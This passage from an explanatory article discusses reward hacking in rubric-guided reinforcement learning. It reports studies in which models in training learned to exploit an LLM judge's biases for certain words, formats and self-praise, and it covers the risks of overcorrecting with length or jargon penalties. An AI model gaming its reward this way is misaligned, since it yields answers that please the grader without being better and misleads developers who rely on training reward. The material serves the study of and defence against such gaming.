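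Mahmoud and colleagues did not test such a change in weights, and they describe the link between the rubrics and the longer answers as a correlation. When the training judge was strong, overall quality also fell much less in science (0.31 points) than in medicine (0.95 points). Other rubrics may do better, particularly for questions with short answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as a form of overfitting, in which the model fits one fixed list of criteria too closely.

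A model in training may find a judge's preference for technical vocabulary especially easily. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to an LLM judge and recorded when a model began to exploit them. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116 of training, one for a special format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478.

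The order matched each feature's odds ratio early in training, meaning its odds of appearing in successful answers divided by its odds of appearing in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. One possible explanation is that ordinary training makes a feature with a high ratio more common, so the model soon earns the bonus by accident. Jargon often accompanies useful information, so a model could quickly discover a bias toward it. This is an extrapolation, because the rewarded words were not jargon and the pattern comes from only six training runs.

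Developers can limit the damage by scoring the model during training with judges that aren't used to train it. In the medical experiment with the weak judge, scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, but the training reward gave no sign that training should stop.

### When the correction goes too far

A blanket penalty on length or technical terms is easy to automate, but it can produce the opposite fault, a preference for plain answers even when they are wrong. Suppose the four-answer test gives a = 1 and b = 0.4, and the developer subtracts 1.6 points from every elaborate answer. This lowers b to −1.2. The plain right answer then beats the elaborate wrong one 90% of the time, but the elaborate right answer beats the plain wrong one only 45% of the time.

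Such a penalty would do harm whenever the short answer leaves out something necessary, such as the case of odd n in a proof about the sum from 1 to n, or a program's checks for invalid input. Technical terms can also be necessary, since "even" and "prime" have exact meanings that a loose paraphrase may lose.

A reward model should usually still prefer the jargon version of some answers. People preferred that version in about a fifth of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, so a model that never preferred it would misjudge those pairs.

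After applying any remedy, a developer should repeat the whole test with new problems, including some that need an elaborate answer. For example, a student might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 using difference operators. Grouping the numbers into fifty pairs that each add to 101 is correct and easier to follow, but it isn't the method the student asked for. A well-corrected reward model should still score the answer that uses difference operators higher.
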